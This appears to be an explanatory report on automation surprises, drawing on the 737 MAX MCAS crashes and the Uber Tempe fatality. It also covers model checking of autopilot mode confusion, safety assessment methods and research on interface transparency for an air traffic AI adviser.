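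Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In both aircraft, the left angle-of-attack sensor gave a false high reading during or soon after take-off. The timeline below is for the Lion Air flight.

| Entry | Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|
| What the system did | Pushed the nose down for 10 seconds once the flaps were up, and again about five seconds after the pilots corrected it; later did so more than 20 times in six minutes |
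| What it displayed | A stick shaker from take-off, alerts that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed, and a turning trim wheel; no alert that named MCAS |
| What the crew expected | No function of this kind, because Boeing had not told them about it |
| When they could have noticed | First sign at take-off, when the stick shaker started, but it pointed to a stall; first sign of repeated automatic trim when the nose-down movement returned after their correction |

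The faulty sensor was the only source of data for the undisclosed system, according to the official Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). The fault had also occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but nobody fixed it because the defect entry was incomplete. Non-disclosure was only part of the explanation, since the investigators listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019).

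Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It rated the hazard "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would notice and correct the problem at once. It expected them to see the trim wheel turn or feel the control column grow heavier, and to counter the movement with ordinary controls. If the nose-down trim continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabilizer, a known fault with a memorised procedure that includes switching off the trim motor.

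Boeing had pilots try this in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might set MCAS off. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with the stick shaker or the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, all of which the pilots on the accident flights faced at once.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It also criticised the rules that allowed this. US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, and gave no clear directions on how to account for multiple alerts. Another FAA guide let designers treat heavy control forces as brief, on the assumption that pilots would relieve them immediately. The FAA and industry had already reported in a joint 2002 study that existing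 ways of assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

The NTSB asked the FAA in seven recommendations to make manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce, to develop validated ways of testing assumptions about pilots, and to require displays that help pilots decide what to do first. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in the NTSB announcement that the pilots in both accidents had not responded as Boeing and the FAA expected.

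The evidence for that statement is strong, because the flight recorders show what the pilots did. The evidence that the number of alerts was the reason is weaker, because the NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and general workload research. It did not analyse the accident pilots' actions in detail or run the missing simulator test.

The Ethiopian accident also shows that telling pilots about a failure may not be enough. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual revision describing the repeated nose-down trim and instructing pilots to leave the trim motor switched off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutoff switches, and the recorded data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column, and the switches had also disabled the pilots' electric trim. The data are consistent with the switches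 being back on about 32 seconds before impact. Five seconds after two short nose-up trim inputs, the automatic system pushed the nose down again.

### The Tempe test-vehicle death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat to supervise it and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

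| Entry | Uber test car in Tempe |
|---|---|
| What the system did | Detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, changed its classification of her several times, recognised an emergency at 1.2 seconds and held off emergency braking |
| What it displayed | The route and the car's movement on a tablet; no warning about Herzberg until a sound 0.2 seconds before impact |
| What the operator expected | Unknown; she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself |
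| When she could have noticed | The NTSB gives no exact time, but found that an attentive operator would probably have seen Herzberg soon enough to avoid or soften the collision; this operator looked up about one second before impact |

The car's learned perception system sorted the objects around it into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other". It first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then alternated between "other" and vehicle before settling for a time on bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's engineers had made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The changing classifications did harm because Uber had designed the tracking software to discard an object's past positions whenever its classification changed. After each change, the system predicted that Herzberg would stay still or, once it had a short new track, that she would travel along the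 next lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

Uber had also designed a one-second delay before emergency braking, because its engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, if braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was 22 metres from Herzberg when it detected the emergency, and would have needed at least 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking Uber allowed.

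The operator was looking down for most of this time. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the data show she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and her phone records show she was streaming a television programme. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest glance there lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

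This was arguably an automation surprise, because few people would predict how the car behaved. It detected an obstacle more than five seconds before the crash, yet it neither braked hard nor warned the person responsible for braking. An attentive operator might also have lost time waiting for the car to slow, since nothing on the tablet showed that the car had misjudged Herzberg's path.

But in an automation surprise, the operator notices that the system's behaviour looks wrong. Nothing in the record shows that this operator noticed the car's behaviour before she looked up and saw someone in front of her. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the automated system as a factor, and gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Failed monitoring describes the accident better, although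 the silent delay could have surprised someone who was watching.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. The cars had cameras pointed at the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings. Streetsblog (2019), citing Bloomberg, reported that five months before the death, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

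### Choosing a remedy

Better displays would probably have helped the Turkish crew most, although theirs already showed RETARD. The Dutch Safety Board recommended assessing an audible low-speed warning, which could reach a pilot occupied with a checklist. The MAX crews had plenty of warnings but needed help identifying the fault behind them and deciding what to do first. In Tempe, a better tablet display would have done little for an operator looking at her phone, and a sound when the delay began would have given her only one extra second.

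Disclosure and training matter most when operators are watching but lack a fact they need, as on the Turkish and Lion Air flights. On the Ethiopian flight, the pilots had a published procedure and still lost control. In Tempe, the operator had completed three weeks of training, and more instruction about the car's software would probably not have changed much.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began checking operators' attention in real time. The NTSB said that these changes began to address the problem. However, an extra person does not guarantee that someone will be watching. The Turkish flight had a third pilot whose job was to watch, but he was busy with the cabin when the speed fell.

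Engineering remedies for all three accidents also reduced the need for operators to step in. Boeing had already developed autothrottle software that compared the two altimeters, but about 1,200 older aircraft, including the Turkish one, could not use it, and tests showed that it did not always prevent the false landing mode. For the MAX, Boeing changed MCAS so that it requires both angle-of-attack sensors to agree, activates only once after a false reading, and never pushes harder than pilots can overcome with the control column.

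Uber made the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking available while its own system was driving. It had previously switched that braking off, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber also gave the NTSB its own estimate that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019).

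Before the accidents, Boeing and Uber had both relied on the operator to deal with these failures. In 2004, Boeing reviewed two flights on which the autothrottle had entered its landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene. Boeing made a similar assumption about MCAS. Uber relied mainly on the person in the driver's seat for protection in an emergency. An assessor who finds "the operator will intervene" in a safety argument should ask what the operator will see or hear at that moment and how many seconds will be left.

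### What hindsight makes look obvious

Anyone reading about the Turkish accident knows that RETARD was the important word, but the crew faced several small oddities over about ten minutes: false landing gear warnings, a second autopilot that would not engage, guidance bars that vanished from the captain's display, and an amber speed brake light. These came from the bad altimeter reading, and only RETARD showed what the autothrottle was doing. Nothing on the voice recorder indicates that any of the pilots noticed it.

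The danger was also less obvious to Boeing than it looks now. The company received about 13,000 reports a year on this family of 737s, and only two of those in 2008 involved the false landing mode. The Dutch Safety Board accepted that the numbers were small but thought Boeing could reasonably have recognised the risk. Many events were never reported to Boeing. The accident aircraft had recorded 148 false altimeter heights in ten months, and pilots reported few of them. Its autothrottle had entered the landing mode on two flights in the two days before the crash. Both crews recovered, and neither recorded the event in the technical log.

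What investigators emphasize can also shape how people later understand an accident. Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* relays a New York Times report that unpublished expert studies blamed Boeing's design and safety assessments more than the Board did. The Board's published report does call the autothrottle design unsafe, so the disagreement seems to be about emphasis.

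On the MAX, "runaway stabilizer" seems the natural diagnosis to someone who knows about MCAS. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts and stopped when the pilots trimmed against it. The crew of the previous Lion Air flight did solve the problem. They used the cutoff switches only after several bursts, then turned the trim back on, saw the fault return and switched it off again. Their success shows that a crew could recover, but not that most crews would do so as quickly as Boeing assumed.

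The video of the Tempe crash makes it look harder to avoid than it was. Herzberg appears out of the darkness only about two seconds before impact, which might suggest that no driver could have stopped. But NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that a person could see considerably more than the camera had recorded.

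## Finding possible surprises before the system is used

An analyst who studies a system before it is used can ask operators what they expect it to do, whereas accident investigators have to infer what operators expected. The analyst writes down what the system does and what operators believe it does, then looks for situations where the two differ. Each difference is a possible surprise, which designers may be able to remove by changing the system, its display or the training.

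The first description comes from specifications, software or test runs. The second comes from manuals, training courses, interviews and incident reports, which show what people believe or were taught. It doesn't have to match any particular operator's beliefs. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, argued that a plausible belief is enough, because the aim is to find designs that mislead people, not to study anyone's mind.

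A group of experts can do the search around a table. If the system follows written rules, a computer can do it exhaustively.

### Running two state machines side by side

A **state machine** is a list of the states something can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. In the formal version of the search, the analyst writes one state machine for the system and another for the operator's belief about it. A **model checker** then runs both through every possible sequence of events and reports any that leaves them mismatched.

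Developers more often look for surprises by having test pilots fly a simulator. A test pilot behaves more like a real pilot than any state machine does, but can try only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thought that a complete search of a simplified model usually finds more problems than partial testing of the real system. His evidence came from computer hardware and communication protocols, which have no operators. He proposed using model checking in addition to experiments with people.

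His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The autopilot's pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs. In VERT SPD it climbs at a set rate, in IAS it climbs at whatever rate keeps a set airspeed, and in ALT HLD it stays at its current altitude. A separate setting, altitude capture, determines whether the climb stops at the altitude the pilot selected. When the aircraft nears that altitude with capture armed, the autopilot disarms capture and changes the pitch mode to ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. If the pilot then selects VERT SPD or IAS, the autopilot will no longer stop the climb at the selected altitude.

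One captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and had armed the autopilot to capture that altitude. Three seconds after he pressed the IAS (indicated airspeed) button, the autopilot switched to altitude capture mode (ALT CAP). A tenth of a second later he adjusted the vertical speed wheel, which put the autopilot into vertical speed mode (VERT SPD) and cancelled the capture. As the aircraft passed through 5,000 feet, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," although capture had armed. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

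Rushby gave his imaginary pilot a simple belief: once armed, capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot switches it off. ALT CAP does not appear in this mental model, because a pilot can reasonably regard it as a detail of how capture works. The autopilot and the pilot agree as long as this condition holds:

pilot believes capture is on = capture is armed OR pitch mode is ALT CAP

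The model checker found a sequence of three events that breaks it.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the autopilot level off? | Does the pilot think so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of climb | VERT SPD | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | No | No | Yes |

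Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had found this problem by examining a specification by hand. They suggested keeping capture armed during ALT CAP and disarming it only when the autopilot enters ALT HLD. Rushby made that change, reran the checker and found a new disagreement. If the pilot armed capture and then selected ALT HLD during the climb, the revised autopilot disarmed capture while the pilot still believed it was armed. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, but had not reported this one.

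Rushby then let ALT HLD suspend capture without disarming it. The third run showed that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during ALT CAP would believe the level-off was cancelled, while the autopilot would continue it. He made the button do nothing during ALT CAP, and the fourth run showed no disagreement. The repaired design can reach seven of the eight combinations of four pitch modes and two capture settings. Each run took about a quarter of a second on a desktop computer of the time.

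The last repair is less complete than the clean result suggests, because in Rushby's program, pressing the disabled button changes neither the autopilot nor the pilot's belief. A pilot who didn't know the button was disabled would think that pressing it had cancelled the level-off. The design passes only if the pilot knows how the button behaves in ALT CAP, the mode that the mental model was supposed to leave out.

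Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that reverses the pilot's belief at random. He gave the autopilot a light that is on whenever capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The checker then found no disagreement after any action by the pilot. This usefully tests whether a display carries enough information, but it assumes that pilots always look at the light and understand it. The Boeing 747 eye-tracking experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption.

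### Criteria for an adequate user model and display

Rushby checked a single belief. In 2002, Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel published more general criteria for judging whether a display and the user model taught with it are adequate for a task. The analyst first decides which states the operator has to tell apart. A pilot who only needs to know whether the aircraft will level off can treat "capture armed" and "ALT CAP" as the same state. The analyst then runs the machine and the user model together and looks for three faults:

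- An **error state**, in which the user model puts the machine in one group of states when it is actually in another.
- A **blocking state**, in which the operator can trigger a change that the user model leaves out.
- An **augmenting state**, in which the user model offers a change that the machine will not make.

If none of these can occur, the display and user model are adequate for that task. The captain's climb through 5,000 feet ended in an error state. The capture button that does nothing creates an augmenting state for any pilot who still believes that pressing it cancels the level-off. These criteria would therefore detect the problem that Rushby's last run missed.

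The criteria also identify displays that training cannot compensate for. If two internal states look the same to the operator but the same button does different things in each, the operator cannot predict what the button will do. The designer has to make the states look different or behave alike. Rushby notes that Degani and Heymann described a case like this in an autopilot then in service.

Under these criteria, an adequate display gives the operator the necessary information, but it need not be noticeable, and the user model need not be easy to remember.

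### What a clean result leaves out

The analyst has to guess or elicit the operator's model, and a guess that assumes operators know more than they do will miss surprises. Trying several models reduces this risk. Rushby suggested turning the instruction manual into a state machine and checking it against the system, or leaving out of the model the parts of the training that pilots rarely use and are likely to forget. He also suggested checking the mental model for one aircraft type, such as the Airbus A320, against the behaviour of another, such as the A340, to find what pilots who change type need to learn. An analyst could do the same with two versions of one system.

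The number of states in a model grows quickly. Fifteen aircraft that can each be at one of ten levels have 10¹⁵ possible arrangements, even without counting speeds or headings. Rushby wrote in 2002 that model checkers routinely handled tens of millions of states, and often far more with symbolic methods. Modelers usually reduce the number of states by leaving out detail. Rushby's model omits the actual altitude and records only whether the aircraft is near the selected altitude or has reached it.

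Formal verification proves properties of a simplified model, or an "appropriately scaled model" in the words of *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu), so the proof does not cover the aircraft itself. Some simplifications add behaviour that the real system doesn't have. Rushby's model, for example, lets the aircraft arrive at an altitude before it has come near it, which is physically impossible. Extra behaviour like this can cause false alarms, but it cannot hide a disagreement of the kind he was looking for. Leaving out something the real system does can hide one. Rushby said he had no idea whether the rules in his model matched the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot.

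In *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, Bolton and Bass (2010) built separate models of the person's mission, how they carry out the task, the interface, the device's automation and the environment. This can catch problems that depend on the task as well as on the modes, but each added model gives the checker more combinations to search.

Rushby's model also does not represent time. The captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed, too soon for anyone to have read the display, but the checker would report the same sequence if he had waited ten seconds. The two cases need different remedies, because a clearer display helps only a pilot who has time to read it. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined model checking with a simulation that represents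 time, to look for such problems early in design.

### What conventional safety assessments miss

Most safety assessors use workshops, hazard lists and diagrams rather than model checkers. One such diagram, the fault tree, traces an unwanted event back to combinations of causes. *Stressing Safety Assessment Methods by Higher Levels of Automation* (Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues, 2022) reviews the methods available for assessing new automation in air traffic control. Most of the team worked for LFV, the Swedish air navigation service.

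They concluded that 15 of 17 methods gave assessors no explicit help finding automation surprises or situation awareness problems. For example, an assessor can put "the controller is surprised" at the top of a fault tree, but has to think of the particular surprise first. The two exceptions were human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability of predefined kinds of human error, and Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which models the operator and the automation as parts of one control loop.

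Meyer and colleagues blamed two common assumptions. Many methods treat a hazard as an event that either happens or does not, but an operator's awareness can be more or less accurate, and a false expectation may produce no visible action. Many also assume that events form a chain, each causing the next. But the effect of a blank screen in a control tower depends on what the controller knew when the screen failed and on the traffic, which depends on the controller's earlier clearances.

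The review is presented as preliminary, and its count is uncertain because it describes 16 methods but gives a total of 17. It also judged the methods from their descriptions. A method that never mentions surprise may still uncover surprises when experienced controllers use it, and the review did not test that.

### The Swedish guideline

Several of the same authors then developed their own method in a project for the Swedish Transport Administration. The final report, *Safety Assessment 2030* (Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues, 2024), separates the surprise from the false expectation behind it. It calls the false expectation a "Discrepancy of Expectation" and treats it as the hazard. The surprise comes later, if the operator notices the mismatch, and can be useful because the operator then has a chance to correct the mismatch.

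The guideline looks for false expectations by way of cues. A critical cue is a piece of information that an operator uses for a safety-critical decision, such as an aircraft's level or a warning. A corruption mode describes how the cue can mislead, for example by being too late, too small or too similar to another. Assessors and experienced operators work through four steps in a workshop:

1. List the automated functions, using the indicators on the interface as a guide.
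2. For each function, list the critical cues it provides, including those needed for recovery when something goes wrong.
3. Give each cue a corruption mode.
4. Describe the hazard: the situation, what the operator expects, and how the corrupted cue lets that expectation differ from what the automation does.

The assessors then rate the consequences in the usual way. The corruption modes closely resemble the guide words in older hazard workshops, which prompt people to consider what happens if something comes early, late or not at all. The Swedish guideline instead applies its prompts to what the operator believes.

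The disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 in 2014 shows that even a simple display can mislead. After controllers lost the aircraft from secondary radar, the airline told them that its flight-following system still showed the aircraft flying. More than two hours after the transponder stopped, the airline explained that the system displayed a projected position and was unreliable for locating the aircraft. The people relying on this critical cue had assumed that it came from the aircraft.

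A single corruption mode can make an accident's cause look simpler than it was. Meyer and colleagues attribute the 2013 Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco partly to an autothrottle indication that was "too small/unclear", but the investigators' finding they quote in support is that high workload reduced one pilot's awareness of what the other was doing.

The project tested the guideline in workshops on three systems. In December 2022, two en-route controllers used it on an AI assistant that, much like the invented adviser, recommends ways to resolve conflicts. They could apply the method but found it hard to think of the relevant cues. In October 2023, two controllers tried it on a workstation for running two airport towers remotely. They struggled to say what they expected, or even which parts of the system counted as automation. In December 2023, two operational experts, two designers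 and a human factors specialist examined a rule-based assistant that can guide an arriving aircraft all the way to landing. They identified many hazards in a day.

Meyer and colleagues suggest that the tower controllers had used most of their equipment for so long that they no longer noticed their own expectations. They also raise the possibility that expectations about simple information displays are harder to identify in general. The workshop results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, partly because the third group had more kinds of expertise and saw a live demonstration first.

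The results are encouraging but weak, because the final report gives only qualitative feedback. The project was meant to compare the guideline with a conventional approach, but the report includes no comparison and no count of hazards found. Experienced safety assessors led the workshops, and Meyer and colleagues suspect that the guideline requires too much prior knowledge. An organisation that uses the guideline should probably start with a demonstration or recording of the system in use, and include someone who knows how the system works internally.

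Controllers' reports can also suggest which surprises to expect. The project surveyed 48 controllers in Malmö and Stockholm, whose tools mainly gather and analyse information, and found that surprises happened with these tools too. The controllers most often blamed a system malfunction (42%), followed by lack of system knowledge and unclear displays (23% each). None of the surprises brought aircraft too close together. In Malmö's incident reports, the causes included wrong operator input and incorrectly set parameters. The system could also calculate two different climb and descent profiles for the same flight, depending on whether it took a military area into account.

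### When the behaviour is learned

A learned component has no written rules for a model checker to search. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report by Honeywell and SRI for NASA, explains that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot write the desired behaviour as explicit logic. An analyst then has no complete specification to compare with the operator's belief about the system.

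Part of the system usually follows written rules, such as those defining the air traffic adviser's two modes and the switch between them. An analyst can model-check these rules while assuming that the learned policy could propose anything. This will produce false alarms, but it can find mode confusions that remain possible however the supplier retrains the policy.

To check the policy itself, the analyst can use Degani and Heymann's idea of states that look alike to the operator but in which the system behaves differently. The analyst takes recorded conflicts, keeps everything on the controller's screen the same, and varies what she cannot see. Suppose changing an aircraft's estimated weight by 10% turns a proposed descent into a proposed turn in 30 of 200 conflicts. In those 30, the controller cannot predict the proposal from her screen. Finding no such conflicts would be weaker evidence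 than a model checker finding none, because the analyst has tried only 200 conflicts and a few weights.

STPA, one of the exceptions in the Swedish review, also works without a list of modes. The analyst draws the loop of decisions, showing the actions each person or machine can take, the feedback each receives, and the assumptions each acts on. For every action, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst works out what false assumption or missing feedback could lead to each dangerous action or omission.

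For example, the adviser might propose a climb clearance based on a wrong estimate of the aircraft's weight. The controller might accept it because she assumes the estimate is right, and notice the problem only when radar shows the aircraft climbing too slowly. After identifying this risk, the designer could add information such as the adviser's assumed climb rate, which the controller could check with the pilot before issuing the clearance.

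Alves and colleagues investigated STPA for cockpits where an autonomous system takes over some of a pilot's work, with landing gear deployment as the example. They warn that the system's model of the aircraft's state may differ from the remaining pilot's. Today's safety arguments often rely on a human taking control when automation cannot handle a situation, and such arguments are harder to defend with fewer humans on board. STPA requires analysts to examine both models, but it gives no probabilities and depends on the analysts to imagine how each error in those models could arise.

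### An expectation table for the air traffic adviser

An analyst could record the results for the invented adviser in a table like the one below. The table adds some details to the example. The adviser has no record of a clearance until the controller enters it, and the newest policy handles overtaking aircraft differently.

| Situation | What the controller expects | What the adviser does | Misleading cue | How to check |
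|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sixteenth aircraft enters the sector in flow mode | Shorter routes will still appear when available | Switches to conflict mode and stops proposing them | Mode label too small; an empty list looks the same in both modes | Model-check the switching rule |
| A conflict looks like yesterday's, but one aircraft is heavier | The same proposal as yesterday | Proposes a turn instead of a climb | The two situations look too similar, because weight is not shown | Vary the weight and keep the screen the same |
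| She has told a pilot by radio to descend but has not entered it | The adviser will allow for the descent | Predicts level flight and misses a conflict below | No proposal appears until too late | Replay traffic with late and missing entries |
| Two aircraft will come too close in 12 minutes | No proposal until she has dealt with nearer traffic | Proposes a turn at once, because an early turn adds fewer miles | Proposal too early, so it looks urgent | Compare the timing with controllers' own plans |
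| One aircraft overtakes another after an update | A level change, as before | Proposes a speed reduction | No sign on the screen that the policy has changed | Run both versions on the same traffic |

The second column is guesswork until the analyst asks controllers. One way to do this is to stop a recording just before the proposal appears and ask several controllers, separately, what the adviser will do next and why. If they disagree, the table needs a row for each belief, because a display or lesson that corrects one belief may not correct the others.

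The missed conflict in the third row should probably come first, because an empty screen looks like confirmation that the descent is safe, and the controller may not find out otherwise until the two aircraft are already close. In the other four rows, she either has a proposal to question or loses only a shorter route.

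## Choosing what the interface shows and explains

The expectation table for the air traffic adviser lists things that the controller cannot see, such as an aircraft's estimated weight, or can easily miss, such as a change of mode. She would have to read these on her screen while keeping aircraft apart, so each item belongs there only if it could change what she does and she has time to use it.

Some automation needs no display. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report on nuclear plants for the US Department of Energy, gives the example of electronic stability control, which corrects a car's loss of grip without involving the driver and saves thousands of lives a year. Boeing also designed MCAS on the 737 MAX to run unseen. The company considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but later merged it with the failure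 indicator for an existing trim system. Hiding a function is reasonable only if the operator will never have to take over from it, and a function that depends on one sensor, as MCAS did, does not meet that condition.

### Chen's three levels of transparency

Much of the research on what an interface should show uses a model that Jessie Chen and other US military researchers published in 2014. Its three levels loosely follow Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025), a paper on digital assistants for aviation, summarises them. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds its estimate of the chance of success and the uncertainty in that estimate.

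Suppose flights 412 and 87 are both at 34,000 feet on crossing routes. The adviser's display might look like this:

| Level | What the controller sees |
|---|---|
| 1 | Conflict mode. Goal: keep 412 and 87 apart. Proposal: 412 descend to 33,000 feet. |
| 1 + 2 | The same, plus: with no action, 3 miles apart at the same level in 8 minutes. Climb ruled out: 412 too heavy (estimate 71 tonnes) to reach 35,000 feet in time. Turn ruled out: 6 extra miles. |
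| 1 + 2 + 3 | The same, plus: expected separation 1,000 feet vertically. 94% chance that no further clearance will be needed. Main doubt: how soon the pilot starts down. |

The model works well as a checklist of what a display could contain, but the evidence that each level improves on the one below is weak. When Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests in 2020, they found that performance sometimes rose with transparency as the model predicts and sometimes did not. Workload mostly stayed the same. Trust rose convincingly in one experiment, but in another only in certain blocks of trials. Few experiments had measured situation awareness, and those found small effects or none. (Skraaning and colleagues give one set of these effects as 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 would mean that the display explained all the variation between people. They call the effects small, so they probably meant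 0.06 to 0.07.)

Nearly all the experiments used military tasks. They are also hard to compare because researchers assigned the same kind of information to different levels in different displays, and sometimes to two levels of one display. Skraaning and colleagues wanted a baseline condition without the transparency information, which would show whether even level 1 helps.

Other results are more favourable. In a presentation on collision-avoidance systems for ships, van de Merwe (2023) quotes a review that found transparency had a "promising effect" on performance, with no added mental workload, when people respond to an automated agent. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. A designer can reasonably expect some transparency to help, but would have to test the level 3 display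 against the level 1 display to know whether it is better.

### Current state and goal

The most realistic evidence on showing a system's state comes from nuclear control rooms. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reported three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. In the first two, crews performed better with transparent displays, which showed what the plant's small automatic functions were doing. These functions included controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block an action until a condition is met.

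In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole operating procedures, and the crews followed its work on separate, purpose-built displays. The benefit did not reappear, so Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle from components to automation that acts as an agent. However, the experiment changed both the kind of automation and the way the displays presented it, so it can't show which change removed the benefit.

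The adviser contains both kinds of automation. Its switch between flow mode and conflict mode follows a simple written rule, much like an interlock, and the control-room results support showing it prominently. The learned policy is more like the procedure automation, for which the results give little reason to expect that a separate panel about its activity will help.

A mode label alone may not be enough, since nine of the pilots in the 747 eye-tracking experiment looked at the wrong mode and did nothing. A slightly longer label, such as "Conflict mode: no shortcuts offered", would also show the controller why the list is empty. This wording is based on what went wrong in the cockpit, but nobody has tested it on controllers.

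### Reasons

An explanation should help an operator tell good advice from bad, but often it only makes the advice more persuasive. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) with about 1,600 online workers, who judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the people. Its advice improved their results. Adding explanations didn't improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

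*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a later re-analysis, suggests one reason. It uses 74 studies from a meta-analysis which had found that people working with AI do no better, on average, than the better of the two alone. When participants got explanations and also learned whether their answers were right, people and AI together tended to outperform either alone. When participants got explanations without that feedback, the two together tended to do worse than the better one alone. The studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not be the cause. It is a plausible cause, though, because people can learn which explanations to believe only if they find out which advice was wrong.

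Air traffic controllers get little feedback of this kind. A controller who rejects a proposal never learns whether it would have worked, and one who accepts it and sees the aircraft stay apart doesn't learn whether a different clearance would have been better. Adding an explanation panel to a live display therefore resembles the conditions in the studies with less favourable results, unless the organisation also shows controllers afterwards how rejected proposals would have turned out, for instance by running them in a simulator.

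Explanations can also be false. A learned policy does not output reasons for its decisions, so engineers usually write a second program to produce them. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues warn that such explanations do not necessarily reflect how the system reached its decision. For example, the second program might produce "412 too heavy to climb" by picking the most influential input and fitting it into a sentence, but the policy may have avoided the climb because climbs were rare in its training data.

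A false explanation does harm even when the advice is right. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), 160 people classified buildings by architectural style, some of them with correct advice and incorrect explanations. Those people learned faulty reasoning, performed worse with the AI, and knew less about how to do the task once the AI was gone. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 136 participants, found that imperfect explanations affected both how much people relied on the AI and how well they performed with it. These effects are more serious for an operator who may have to work without the system than for someone sorting photographs.

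A designer can test some explanations. To check the line about weight, the designer reruns the policy on the same traffic with flight 412 ten tonnes lighter. If the policy now proposes a climb, weight affected the choice. If it still proposes a descent, the explanation is misleading and the designer should remove it. Passing the test shows only that weight mattered in that case, but that is a better reason to show the explanation than controllers finding it convincing. The line also gives the controller a figure to check with the pilot, which "best option given current traffic" would not.

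### Predicted next actions

People are poor at guessing what an AI system will do. Kandul and colleagues (2023) asked participants to watch landings in a simple spacecraft game and guess whether each would succeed. Participants predicted the AI's landings less well than those of human players, and underestimated how large the difference was. This result supports showing operators what the AI will do next, although the experiment did not test such a display.

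Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, list predictable behaviour as one of 14 heuristics for systems that share a task with people. They say a display should let users predict, to a reasonable degree, what data the system is likely to receive, what it will do with that data, and how the system is changing over time. Under a related heuristic, a display should show the current mode, the system's goal in that mode, and the conditions that will trigger a switch to another mode.

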